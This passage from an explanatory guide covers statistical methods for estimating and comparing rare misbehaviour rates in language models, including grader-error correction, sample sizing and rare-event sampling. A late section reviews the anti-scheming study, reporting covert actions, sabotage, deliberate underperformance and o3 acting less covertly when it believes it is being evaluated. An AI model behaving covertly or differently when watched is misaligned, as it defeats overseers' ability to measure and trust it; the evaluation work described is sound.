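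[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] ÷ (s − f)²

Here p is the observed rate in n responses, s is the sensitivity, f is the false-positive rate, and the calibration set contains m₁ events and m₀ non-events. For model A, with 1,000 labelled non-events and 100 labelled events, the standard error is 0.32 percentage points, larger than the rate of 0.2%. The third term is negligible because θ² is tiny. The best mix of human labels here is about 33 non-events per event, according to Lee and colleagues' allocation rule.

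Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 20,000 labelled non-events. Labelling all 4,000 responses by hand would be less work. The correction is worth the effort when many later tests can use the same calibration set, or when the test itself covers hundreds of thousands of responses.

The evaluator can use simulation to carry the uncertainty into an interval for the ratio. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a single rate. It redraws the grader's error rates and the data 10,000 times and applies the formula each time. For a ratio, the evaluator corrects both rates in each draw, divides them, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting ratios. In the example, with 1,000 labelled non-events, about a quarter of the draws give a baseline of zero or less, so the interval has no finite upper limit.

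Published error rates may not be defined the way the formula requires. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a "false positive rate" of 3.7% from a human audit of 270 graded responses, which is 10 wrong flags divided by all 270 responses. The formula needs wrong flags divided by safe responses only. The paper's other figures imply that only about 75 of the responses were safe, which makes the rate about 13%.

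### When correction breaks down

When a grader's error rates differ between models, applying the same correction to both can increase the distortion. In the earlier example, the two models had equal true rates, but B appeared 1.7 times as bad as A. Applying A's false-positive rate of 0.5% to both raises that ratio to (1.178 − 0.5) ÷ (0.679 − 0.5), or 3.8. Fiedler found the same problem in the biology test, where a correction based on Qwen's error rates increased Gemma's apparent deficit from 12.7 to 33 points. Correcting each model with its own error rates brought the estimated difference close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's error rates for each model, with intervals, and weakening the claim when those rates are high or clearly differ between models.

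If the observed rate is below the estimated false-positive rate, the corrected rate is negative. This happens easily at low rates. Even if the evaluator knows that the false-positive rate is exactly 0.5%, in about one run in five model A will by chance get 10 or fewer flags, when 10 are expected from false positives alone. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such results to zero. Its threshold is an estimated false-positive rate of 3.2%, based on 3 false positives among 94 non-events, with an exact interval of about 0.7% to 9%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one data set was estimated from 3 labels, and three of that data set's four corrected rates were negative. If the baseline rate is set to zero, the risk ratio is undefined.

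The formula also fails if the grader hardly separates events from non-events. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that sensitivity must exceed the false-positive rate, and proposes a constrained maximum-likelihood method as an alternative. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an extreme case involving an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. No correction can recover a rate from zero flags and zero sensitivity. The gate wasn't connected to the language model's quality scores, so the failure came more from the system's design than from the grader's judgment.

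### Combining human and machine labels

Prediction-powered inference starts from the machine labels and uses human labels to remove their bias. People label a random subset of the responses, and the estimate is

machine rate on all responses + (human rate − machine rate) on the subset

A refinement called PPI++ gives the machine labels less weight when they predict the human ones poorly. For yes-or-no labels, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula. But PPI++ requires the human-labelled subset to contain events in the same proportion as the test. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen formula remains valid when the proportions differ, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. This makes the formula suitable for rare behaviour, because an evaluator will usually want to add events to the subset.

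Arawjo's 2026 paper introduces evalstats, a Python package that builds this method into standard tests for small evaluations. Arawjo checked nine corrected tests on simulated data in which the conditions being compared did not differ. Arawjo ran each test on 200 data sets in each of 2,046 scenarios, which varied the grader's bias and noise, the sample size and the number of human labels. The corrected tests kept their false alarm rate close to the intended 5%, but tests on raw machine labels did not. When the grader gave yes-or-no labels with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, tests on the raw labels produced false alarms about 37% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and researchers usually call a score of 0.81 almost perfect.

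In one demonstration, Arawjo averaged six language models' scores for 860 real essays on four topics. The scores' agreement with human raters was "substantial" by the usual standard, with a weighted kappa of 0.66. A test for differences between topics gave p = 0.00019 with the uncorrected model scores, but p = 0.47 with human scores for all 860 essays. After correction with 30 human scores per topic, the p-value was 0.31. In 300 repetitions with different random subsets, the corrected test was significant 5% of the time.

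When Baumann and colleagues tested such corrections in replications of social science studies, two methods reduced false positives to the intended level but raised the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. Without correction, mixtures of human and machine labels gave 30 to 40% false positives, compared with about 10% for 100 human labels alone.

The benefit of machine labels depends on ρ², the squared correlation between them and the human labels. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, at which each human label is as useful as about one and a half without the grader, and not using the grader below 0.2. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, the grader in this section's example has a ρ² of 0.85 when the true rate is 20%, but only 0.24 at model A's rate of 0.2%.

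Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, with a minimum of 15. At a rate of 0.2%, 30 random responses have a 6% chance of including an event. In 86% of such samples, people and the grader would agree on every response, and the method would estimate the grader's error as zero. To guard against this, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items per condition, one false positive and one missed event. With 30 labels and full weight on the machine labels, these items add a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points, many times either model's rate. The package also compares averages, so it gives intervals for the risk difference, not the ratio.

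## How many samples to collect

The test of models A and B, with 2,000 responses each, was too small. If their true rates are 0.2% and 0.6%, a test of that size would show a statistically significant difference only about half the time. An evaluator can choose a large enough sample by working out how many events the comparison needs, then how many responses would produce that many events.

### From events to responses

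A common target is 80% power, which means that a true ratio of θ would give a significant result at the 5% level in 80% of repeated tests. For this, the true log ratio must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. An estimate is significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and with the extra 0.84, only 20% of estimates fall short of that threshold.

Suppose the evaluator expects m events from the baseline model and θm from the other, in samples of equal size. When events are rare, the variance of the log ratio is about (1 + 1/θ)/m. Setting ln θ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for m gives

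m = 7.85 × (1 + 1/θ) ÷ (ln θ)²

Dividing m by the baseline rate gives the number of responses per model:

| True ratio | Expected baseline events | Responses per model at a baseline of 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 80 | 8,000 | 80,000 | 800,000 |
| 2 | 25 | 2,450 | 24,500 | 245,000 |
| 3 | 9 | 870 | 8,700 | 87,000 |

Comparing A and B with a baseline of 0.2% and a risk ratio of 3 requires about 4,300 responses per model. Raising the power to 90% requires a third more. Medical researchers choose sample sizes for trials in much the same way, and *A new approach for sizing trials with composite binary endpoints* (2018) gives a sample-size formula for the risk ratio at any chosen power and significance level.

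Simulations in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) support planning around the number of events. When the number of events was fixed, a larger total sample did not improve power, which stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 for two standard tests of association. With 500 events, every test had a power of 1.

### Where the formula stops being reliable

The formula relies on the log interval's approximation, which is inaccurate when the expected counts are very small. At a true ratio of 3 the formula is still adequate, since the exact conditional test's power is also about 80%. At a true ratio of 10 it gives only 1.6 expected baseline events. About one evaluation in five would then have no baseline events, leaving the log interval undefined. The exact test would still detect the difference about 95% of the time, but the evaluator would learn little about its size. With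 2 and 16 events, for example, the log interval around the ratio of 8 runs from 1.8 to 35. A sensible rule is to plan for at least 10 baseline events, however large the expected ratio.

The required sample size also depends on a guess at the baseline rate. If the evaluator plans for 0.2% and the true rate is 0.1%, the test yields half the expected events and its power falls from 80% to about 50%. A small pilot test or an earlier model's rate can improve the guess.

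Clustered responses multiply the required number of responses by the design effect. Grader errors can raise it even more. With the grader from the previous section, which makes the ratio of 3 appear as 1.5, detecting a difference takes about 10,700 responses per model instead of 4,300.

*Power and sample size calculations for testing the ratio of reproductive values* (2023) gives an example from epidemiology that requires a sample of 1,273 if the test for the characteristic of interest makes no errors. The required sample rises to 2,540 if the test can make errors, and to 4,434 if, in addition, some infected people pass on far more infections than others.

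### Planning for precision

Power only concerns whether the interval will exclude 1. If the size of the ratio matters, the evaluator can choose a factor F and collect enough events for the 95% interval to extend by no more than F either way. This takes

m = 3.84 × (1 + 1/θ) ÷ (ln F)²

baseline events:

| Interval extends by a factor of | Events per model if the rates are equal | Baseline events if the ratio is 3 |
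|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 47 | 31 |
| 1.2 | 231 | 154 |

At a baseline rate of 0.1%, a model produces an average of one event per 1,000 responses, so estimating a ratio near 1 to within a factor of 1.2 takes 231,000 responses from each model. If the total number of responses is limited, the most precise estimate comes from collecting √θ times as many from the baseline model as from the other, where θ is the risk ratio. For a ratio of 3, this split needs only 7% fewer responses than equal samples to reach the same precision, so equal samples are usually good enough.

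### Sampling until enough events have occurred

An evaluator who can't guess the baseline rate can fix the number of events instead of the number of responses, as Mendo's procedure does. One simple design takes one response from each model in turn until the two have produced 35 events in total. If the rates are equal, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 11 occurs 4.1% of the time. If B's rate is three times A's, B produces at least 24 of the 35 events about 86% of the time. This takes about 4,400 responses per model at rates of 0.2% and 0.6%. The exact conditional interval suits this design well because the design fixes the total number of events.

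A variation is to sample each model separately until it has produced, say, 16 events. The risk ratio of B to A is then the number of responses A needed divided by the number B needed. Its interval runs from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate, and the baseline count can't be zero. Either design needs a maximum number of responses, in case the behaviour hardly ever occurs.

The first rule is safe because it ignores which model produced the events. Stopping as soon as the result looks significant is misleading, because each extra look adds another chance of a false alarm. If the models are identical and each look alone has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8% with two equally spaced looks, 14% with five, and 19% with ten. An evaluator who kept looking forever would eventually get one. Stopping early also exaggerates real differences, because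 the test tends to end when the ratio is high by chance.

An evaluator who wants to check the results along the way can use a stricter threshold, as long as the number of checks is set in advance. With five checks, requiring p to be below 0.016 at each keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

### OpenAI's detection threshold

Before inspecting GPT-5.4's data from real use, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that no new type of misbehaviour would occur in 0.00286% or more of conversations. They assumed, as described earlier, that the audit finds any type with at least ten occurrences and that there are at most ten new types. They allowed a 5% chance of missing at least one type at or above this rate, or 0.5% for each of the ten. A type expected to occur 20 times has a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times, so they set the threshold at 20 in about 700,000 conversations,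 or 1 in 35,000.

If a single occurrence of a single type were enough, the expected count would only have to be 3. Allowing for ten types alone raises it to 5.3, and requiring ten occurrences alone raises it to 15.7, so the audit's limited sensitivity raises the required count much more than the number of types does. With both requirements, ruling out a new behaviour at a rate of 1 in a million would take 20 million conversations.

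The audit found no new type in GPT-5.4's conversations. The only evidence that it would have found one is a retrospective test on a single, fairly common behaviour (calculator hacking). Comparing a behaviour's rate across models also takes more events than detecting it. Ten events from each of two models give the ratio of their rates only to within a factor of 2.4.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest sampling in a way that makes misbehaviour more likely and then correcting for the bias, which several recent methods do.

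### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws responses from a model altered to show the behaviour more often, then weights each response to correct for the alteration. The weight is the response's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimated rate is the sum of the weights of the responses that show the behaviour, divided by the total number of responses drawn.

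Suppose the original model misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 responses and the altered model misbehaves in 20%. Of 500 responses sampled from the altered model, about 100 will show misbehaviour. Their average weight is 0.0005, so the estimated rate for the original model is 100 × 0.0005 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 responses from the original model would usually give no misbehaviour.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this to five openly available models. They created the altered versions by shifting the numbers a model computes while it writes. On 313 harmful requests, they compared estimates from 1,000 altered samples per request with counts from 10,000 ordinary ones. The two generally agreed, although the comparison left out requests with no events in the ordinary samples. Across all their experiments,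 the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also did at least as well as ordinary sampling at estimating rates of flattery and invented facts, with a larger advantage for the rarer behaviour.

A stronger alteration produces more events but also more uneven weights. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate these two sources of error. If r is the share of altered responses that show the behaviour, D measures how unevenly the alteration amplifies different forms of it, and N is the number of draws, the relative variance of the estimate is

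((1 − r)/r + D/r) ÷ N

With r at 20%, 500 draws and perfectly even amplification, the standard error is 9% of the rate. If D is 10 instead, the standard error rises to 33%. Angell and colleagues therefore look for a mild alteration that keeps the error low, and some of their altered models switch back to the original model after the first part of a response.

D is hardest to measure when it is large. If the behaviour takes several forms and the altered model almost never produces one of them, a batch can contain many events with similar weights and still miss much of the true rate. Suppose models A and B have the same rate, and each misbehaves in two equally common forms. If the altered version of A produces only one form and the altered version of B produces both, A's estimate will be half its true rate. The ratio of B's rate to A's will then appear to be 2 instead of 1, probably with a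 narrow interval.

Ordinary errors also combine in a ratio. If each model's estimate is typically off by a factor of 2 and the errors are independent, the ratio is typically off by a factor of about 2.7. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that underestimates can miss real failures and overestimates create false alarms. In a ratio, however, underestimating the baseline rate raises the risk of a false alarm, because it makes the other model look worse.

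### Extrapolating between two versions of a model

Logit-path extrapolation uses two versions of a model, one of which shows the behaviour often. A language model writes text one piece at a time, and at each step it computes scores (logits) that determine the probability of every possible next piece. The evaluator mixes the two versions' scores in different proportions, measures the rate at mixtures where the behaviour is common, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate. Extending the line gives an estimate of the rate for the model of interest.

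For example, if the rate is 10% with 40% of the weight on the safer version and 1% with 60%, extending the line gives 0.1% at 80% and 0.01% at 100%. Small measurement errors grow as the line is extended. If chance doubled the second measurement to 2%, the final estimate would be 0.08%, eight times as high.

In tests on Qwen 3 4B, this method matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs. But those tests measured how well it separated requests that the model sometimes complied with from requests that it never complied with in 100,000 tries. A method can do that well even if all its estimates are ten times too high. If it has this bias for one model and not for another, their risk ratio will be wrong by a factor of ten.

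*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a version that needs only one labelled batch. It exaggerates the difference between two stages of a model's training until failures are common. The failures in the batch give both the rate at that point and the slope of the line, because the evaluator can calculate how quickly the probability of each failing response changes with the amount of exaggeration. In tests on rates of insecure code, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of 3 of direct counts. Each batch had 1,024 labelled samples, but choosing how far to exaggerate the difference required many more unlabelled ones.

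The same batch also gives an importance sampling estimate. For one coding task, the results for an earlier stage of training and a later, safer one were:

| Method | Earlier stage | Later stage (baseline) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct counts | 0.39% | 0.012% | 33 |
| Extrapolation | 2.0% | 0.016% | 125 |
| Importance sampling | 0.51% | 0.00016% | 3,300 |

Direct sampling found 20 and 21 failures at the two stages, so the log interval for the true ratio runs from about 18 to 60. Importance sampling and extrapolation both gave ratios far outside that interval. Importance sampling was nearly right for the earlier stage, but the amplified batch contained none of the failing programs found in the later stage's direct sample, so its estimate for that stage was about 77 times too low. Extrapolation was close for the later stage but five times too high for the earlier one. On another task,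 where the batch contained nearly all the failing programs, the direct ratio was 80, and the other two methods gave 52 and 94.

An evaluator who uses either method to estimate a ratio should therefore check the method's estimates against direct counts for both models, at least on prompts where the behaviour is common enough to count. Both methods also require the models' internal probabilities, which companies often don't provide to outsiders.

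### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the highest probabilities that prompts in a small test produce the behaviour to forecast the highest probability among many more prompts. Their method assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks towards zero by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the highest probability is 1 in a million among 100 prompts and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000, its base-10 logarithm shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. The forecast logarithm is then −2.67 for 10,000 prompts and −1.78 for 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%.

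The forecasting method fits a trend to the ten highest probabilities, so the forecast depends heavily on which prompts were in the test. In tests of misuse with up to 1,000 prompts, 72% of forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was a factor of about 50, which suggests that some misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. The trend-based forecasts were far more accurate for multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions.

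Dividing one model's forecast by another's gives the ratio of the risks on their worst prompts, which can differ greatly from the ratio of their average rates. This ratio also depends on the number of prompts, because both risks rise towards 100% as the number grows, which moves the ratio towards 1. Jones and colleagues used pairs of forecasts to predict which of two prompt-writing models would find the riskier prompt for a given budget. The prediction was right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. It was right in 79% of the settings where the true probabilities differed by a factor of more than 100.

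### Other rare-event methods

Some methods don't need an altered model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but periodically shift sampling towards unfinished responses that seem likely to end in the event. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, repeatedly rewrite the end of a response, favour rare results when choosing which changes to keep, and then correct for that preference. They tested this on a very small model trained on children's stories. When Yang and colleagues tried it on events with known probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, it found none. Yang and colleagues' own method trains the altered model directly, and they tested it on events as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events on one small model, 95% of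 the method's estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event using only a model's responses. The method splits the event into stages of increasing severity and multiplies their conditional probabilities. For instance, if each of three stages has a 10% chance once the previous one is reached, the event has a rate of 0.1%. Eshra and colleagues applied the method to excessively long and repetitive responses, using artificial prompts built from another model's vocabulary. Every model faces the same distribution of prompts, so a ratio between models is meaningful for that distribution, but they warn against reading the probabilities as rates in real use.

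### Prompts chosen to provoke the behaviour

The cheapest way to get more events is to use prompts that provoke them, but the resulting ratio may not hold in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues report rates both on difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and in real conversations. In some categories the two even changed in opposite directions:

| Category and change of model | Ratio of new rate to old on difficult prompts | Ratio in real use |
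|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hate, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 2.3 | 0.56 |

Over all 27 changes in the nine categories, the difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly only 16 times.

One cause is how evaluators select such prompts. Suppose A and B each fail on 0.2% of ordinary prompts, but B fails on only half of the prompts that A fails. If an evaluator tests both models only on the prompts that A failed, A fails all of them and B fails half. B then looks twice as safe, although the two models fail equally often in ordinary use. Selecting the prompts that B failed would reverse the result.

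Wording alone can also change a ratio. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 0.02% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 1 in a million for Phi-4, a ratio of roughly 215. One rewording raised the estimates to 45% and 19%, a ratio of 2.4. Noise could explain part of the change, because the researchers chose that rewording for having the highest estimate for each model, and the original Phi-4 estimate is too low to check by plain sampling. But noise is unlikely to explain all of it.

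If the evaluator knows how common each kind of prompt is in ordinary use, weighting can correct for the selection. Suppose 1% of ordinary prompts are risky, and the evaluator tests each model on 1,000 risky prompts and 1,000 others. A misbehaves on 200 of the risky prompts, B on 600, and neither on the rest. Weighting the results by 1% and 99% gives rates of 0.2% and 0.6%, based on hundreds of events instead of the 4 and 12 expected from 2,000 ordinary prompts. But if A misbehaved on just one of the other prompts, its weighted rate would rise by about 0.1 percentage points to 0.3%, and the ratio would fall from 3 to 2. The evaluator therefore also needs a large sample of the prompts that seem harmless before trusting the weighted ratio.

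## Reporting a ratio and judging a reported one

A report should start with the event counts and sample sizes for both models, because readers can use them to calculate the rates, the ratio, the difference and a rough interval, but can't recover the counts from a ratio alone. It should then give both rates, the ratio and the difference, with an interval for each, and name the interval method. It should also state how the responses cluster, how often the grader errs and how many comparisons the evaluator made, because readers can't work these out from the counts.

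### A model paragraph

For models A and B, with invented details about the prompts and the grader, the report could read:

> Model B showed the behaviour in 12 of 2,000 responses (0.60%) and model A in 4 of 2,000 (0.20%). B's rate was 3.0 times A's (95% interval 1.02 to 10.5), or 0.40 percentage points higher (0.01 to 0.85). Both intervals are skewness-corrected score intervals. Each model answered its own 2,000 prompts once. Human checkers, who did not see the models' names, confirmed all 16 of the grader's flags. In a separate test, the grader caught 90 of 100 planted events. We compared ten behaviours and chose this one in advance as the main comparison.

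If the models had shared prompts, the paragraph would also need the number of prompts that triggered both. The sentence that states the conclusion depends on the result:

| Result | Events in A and B | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear | 4 of 2,000 and 12 of 2,000 | "The results suggest that B has the higher rate, but the true ratio could be close to 1 or as high as about 10." |
| Clear difference | 40 of 20,000 and 120 of 20,000 | "B has the higher rate. The ratio is 3.0 (2.1 to 4.3) and the difference is 0.40 percentage points (0.28 to 0.53)." |
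| No events in A | 0 of 2,000 and 8 of 2,000 | "A showed no events, but its true rate could be as high as 0.18%. B's rate is at least 1.7 times A's, with no upper limit on the ratio, and 0.40 percentage points higher (0.12 to 0.79)." |

The first result gets the cautious wording even though its interval just excludes 1, because one fewer event in B would bring the lower bound below 1.

Developers seldom publish this much. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, proposes a longer template of 22 fields for safety tests that find no harmful outputs. A preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers found only one result that gave both an exact event count and an exact denominator for a harm rate. None described the clustering. Reporting is also incomplete in fairness evaluations of AI hiring tools, where *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness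 Evaluation* (2026) found that 21 of 28 sets of results were single figures with no measure of variability.

Even exact counts can mislead if the unit is unclear. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The exact interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the total number of such responses. If one such response was enough for a prompt to be counted, the total was between 4 and 20, and the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. A risk ratio per response with this model as the baseline could therefore be wrong by up to a factor of five, even without sampling noise.

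Rounding causes a similar problem at low rates. Rates reported as 0.2% and 0.6% could be 0.15% to 0.25% and 0.55% to 0.65%, so the ratio could be between 2.2 and 4.3. Rounded to whole percentages, A's rate becomes 0% and B's becomes 1%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns that a reported 0% without a denominator or a rounding convention doesn't establish that there were no events. In a sample of 2,000, there could have been as many as 9.

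### How people respond to relative and absolute figures

*Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 Cochrane review by Akl and colleagues, combined 35 studies, with 83 comparisons, of how the choice of format affects readers. For example, some participants read that a treatment cut a risk by half, and others that it cut the risk from 10% to 5%. People who saw the relative figure judged the effect to be 0.41 standard deviations larger (95% interval 0.03 to 0.79) and found it more persuasive, by 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81). People understood the two formats about equally well, with a difference of 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43). Health professionals and the public responded alike. None of the studies measured what people then did, and none included policy makers.

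Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) later reviewed 205 findings from 101 studies in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*. They also found strong evidence that relative differences make a treatment seem more effective than absolute ones do, and moderate to strong evidence that they have more effect on what people intend to do. Charts that showed only the people affected, without the rest of the group, also made effects seem larger. A bar chart of two rare behaviours may do the same if its axis stops just above the higher rate.

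The evidence on understanding is more mixed. In *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024) gave 101 dentists an invented treatment for gum disease. Treatment with antibiotics reduced the number of patients who would lose several teeth from 4 in 100 to 2 in 100. Half of the dentists who saw absolute numbers correctly answered that 2 patients in 100 would benefit, compared with 29% of those who saw a 50% reduction. For treatment without antibiotics, the figures were 33% and 25%, a gap that chance could easily explain. Of the dentists who saw relative reductions, 69% greatly overestimated the benefit, as did 45% of those who saw absolute numbers. Both groups had been told the baseline rate, so printing it next to a ratio doesn't guarantee that readers will use it.

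Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, tested both formats in a live BBC news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. One version gave the risk as falling from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100, and the other as falling by 50%. Among the 1,093 readers analysed, those who saw only the 50% were typically wrong by 11 percentage points when they estimated the higher risk, while those who had read the absolute figures typically recalled them exactly. Some gap was inevitable, because the first group had to estimate a number that the second group had been shown. Readers rated the two versions as equally interesting and equally easy to understand.

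The median guesses in the relative group, 17 and 9 in 100, were close to the truth. Readers probably had some idea of how common cognitive decline is. Few people have a similar sense of how often a language model deceives its users, so their guesses about an unstated baseline could be much worse.

### Medical guidelines and the case for relative figures

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the main reporting guideline for randomised trials, asks authors to give both a relative and an absolute effect for every yes-or-no outcome, each with a confidence interval. In its model table, 429 of 1,344 premature babies given early treatment died or still needed oxygen, compared with 514 of 1,346 given delayed treatment. The risk ratio is 0.84 (0.75 to 0.93) and the difference is −6.3 percentage points (−9.9 to −2.7). The document also describes the common error of giving a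 confidence interval for each group instead of one for the effect.

Many authors ignore the advice. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8 to 20% of trials reported both measures.

The FDA's *Presenting Quantitative Efficacy and Risk Information in Direct-to-Consumer (DTC) Promotional Labeling* (2023) makes similar, nonbinding recommendations for drug advertising in the United States. A company that claims a 50% reduction in strokes should state, just as prominently, that 1% of treated patients had a stroke compared with 2% of the control group. It shouldn't round percentages below 1 to whole numbers, or use a low probability to play down a serious harm.

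CONSORT and *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* both accept the usual argument that ratios carry over to groups with a different baseline better than differences do. The latter also warns that relative figures alone can lead readers to overestimate effects on rare outcomes.

Absolute figures can also make an important effect look trivial. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, 90 of 132 general practitioners (68%) would take a drug that halved their risk of dying from heart disease within ten years. Only 25 of 136 (18%) would take one that raised their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, which is the same effect. The second wording is absolute, but it also counts survivors instead of deaths, which may explain part of the difference. The experiment doesn't show which group chose better, because halving a 2% risk of death may well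 be worth a daily pill.

### The anti-scheming study

OpenAI's claim of a roughly 30-fold reduction in covert actions comes from a study with Apollo Research, which ran most of the tests. The researchers trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a written set of rules before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to refuse and alert people if it can't comply. According to Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), the training used a narrow set of situations that gave the models an incentive to break rules secretly. The tests were much broader, with 26 evaluations and more than 180 environments, and included other failures such as sabotage and deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI says different researchers built the test environments independently.

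The table also includes two less prominent results. In one, o4-mini received further training in skills such as coding after its anti-scheming training. In the other, OpenAI tested for deception in conversations that resemble real ChatGPT use. The ratio is the rate before anti-scheming training divided by the rate after it, so the low rate is in the denominator.

| Test | Before | After | Ratio | Range from rounding alone | Difference |
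|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% | 32.5 | 29 to 37 | 12.6 points |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 29 | 25 to 35 | 8.4 points |
| Covert actions, o4-mini after further training | 8.7% | 0.8% | 11 | 10 to 12 | 7.9 points |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 17.2 points |

Given rounding, o3's ratio could be anywhere from about 29 (12.95 ÷ 0.45) to 37 (13.05 ÷ 0.35), but rounding changes the difference by at most 0.1 points. The further training also affected the ratio much more than the difference. It cut o4-mini's ratio from 29 to 11 but reduced the difference only from 8.4 to 7.9 points.

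Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Apollo Research's summary gives event counts or confidence intervals. If the rates are events divided by independent runs, 1,000 runs of o3 at each stage would contain about 130 events before training and 4 after, and the log interval for the ratio would be 12 to 88. With 10,000 runs at each stage, it would be 24 to 45. Repeated runs in the same environment would widen both intervals. Chance can't plausibly explain the whole drop, though, because even 250 runs at each stage would contain about 32 events before training and, at a rate of 0.4%, one after.

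The 0.4% could also be an average of 26 separate rates. If so, the rate could be about 10% in one evaluation and zero in the other 25, which would call for a very different response from a rate of 0.4% in all 26. OpenAI acknowledges that rare but serious failures remained.

The realistic chats gave a far smaller ratio than the scheming tests but a larger difference. OpenAI measured the two differently and cautions against comparing them directly. It doesn't fully understand why the relative reduction was smaller in the chats, but suggests that the models' awareness of being tested may be one reason.

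After the training, the share of samples in which o3's reasoning included a statement that it was being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. For o4-mini, the share rose from 0.9% to 5.5%. o3 took more covert actions when the researchers removed these statements from its reasoning and fewer when they inserted them. Some of the measured improvement may therefore disappear when a model doesn't think it is being tested.

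A small effect of this kind can change the ratio a great deal. The trained o3 mentioned being evaluated in 4.5% of samples. If, without this awareness, it would have acted covertly in 13% of those samples, which is the untrained model's overall rate, its own overall rate would rise by about 0.6 points, from 0.4% to 1.0%. The ratio would fall from 32.5 to about 13, while the difference would fall only from 12.6 to 12.0 points. The true effect could be larger, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

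The study is good evidence that the training greatly reduced covert actions in tests like these, but weak evidence for a 30-fold reduction in ordinary use. In the one test based on realistic conversations, the reduction was about half. Apollo Research itself considers the method insufficient in its current form.

### From a rate to a number of events

A difference that is negligible in one conversation can add up across all of a model's users. If a behaviour rises from 1 to 3 per million responses, the difference is 0.0002 percentage points. Over a billion responses, that is 2,000 extra events, on top of the 1,000 expected at the old rate.

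Measuring such rates directly would take about 9 million responses per model. An evaluator can instead test what share of harmful requests a model doesn't refuse and multiply that share by an estimate of how common such requests are in real use, as *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) does. Suppose one request in 100,000 asks for help with a particular crime, and one model complies with 10% of these requests and another with 30%. Their overall rates are then 1 and 3 per million requests. This calculation depends on an accurate estimate of how common the requests are, and it assumes that real requests succeed as often as the test prompts do.

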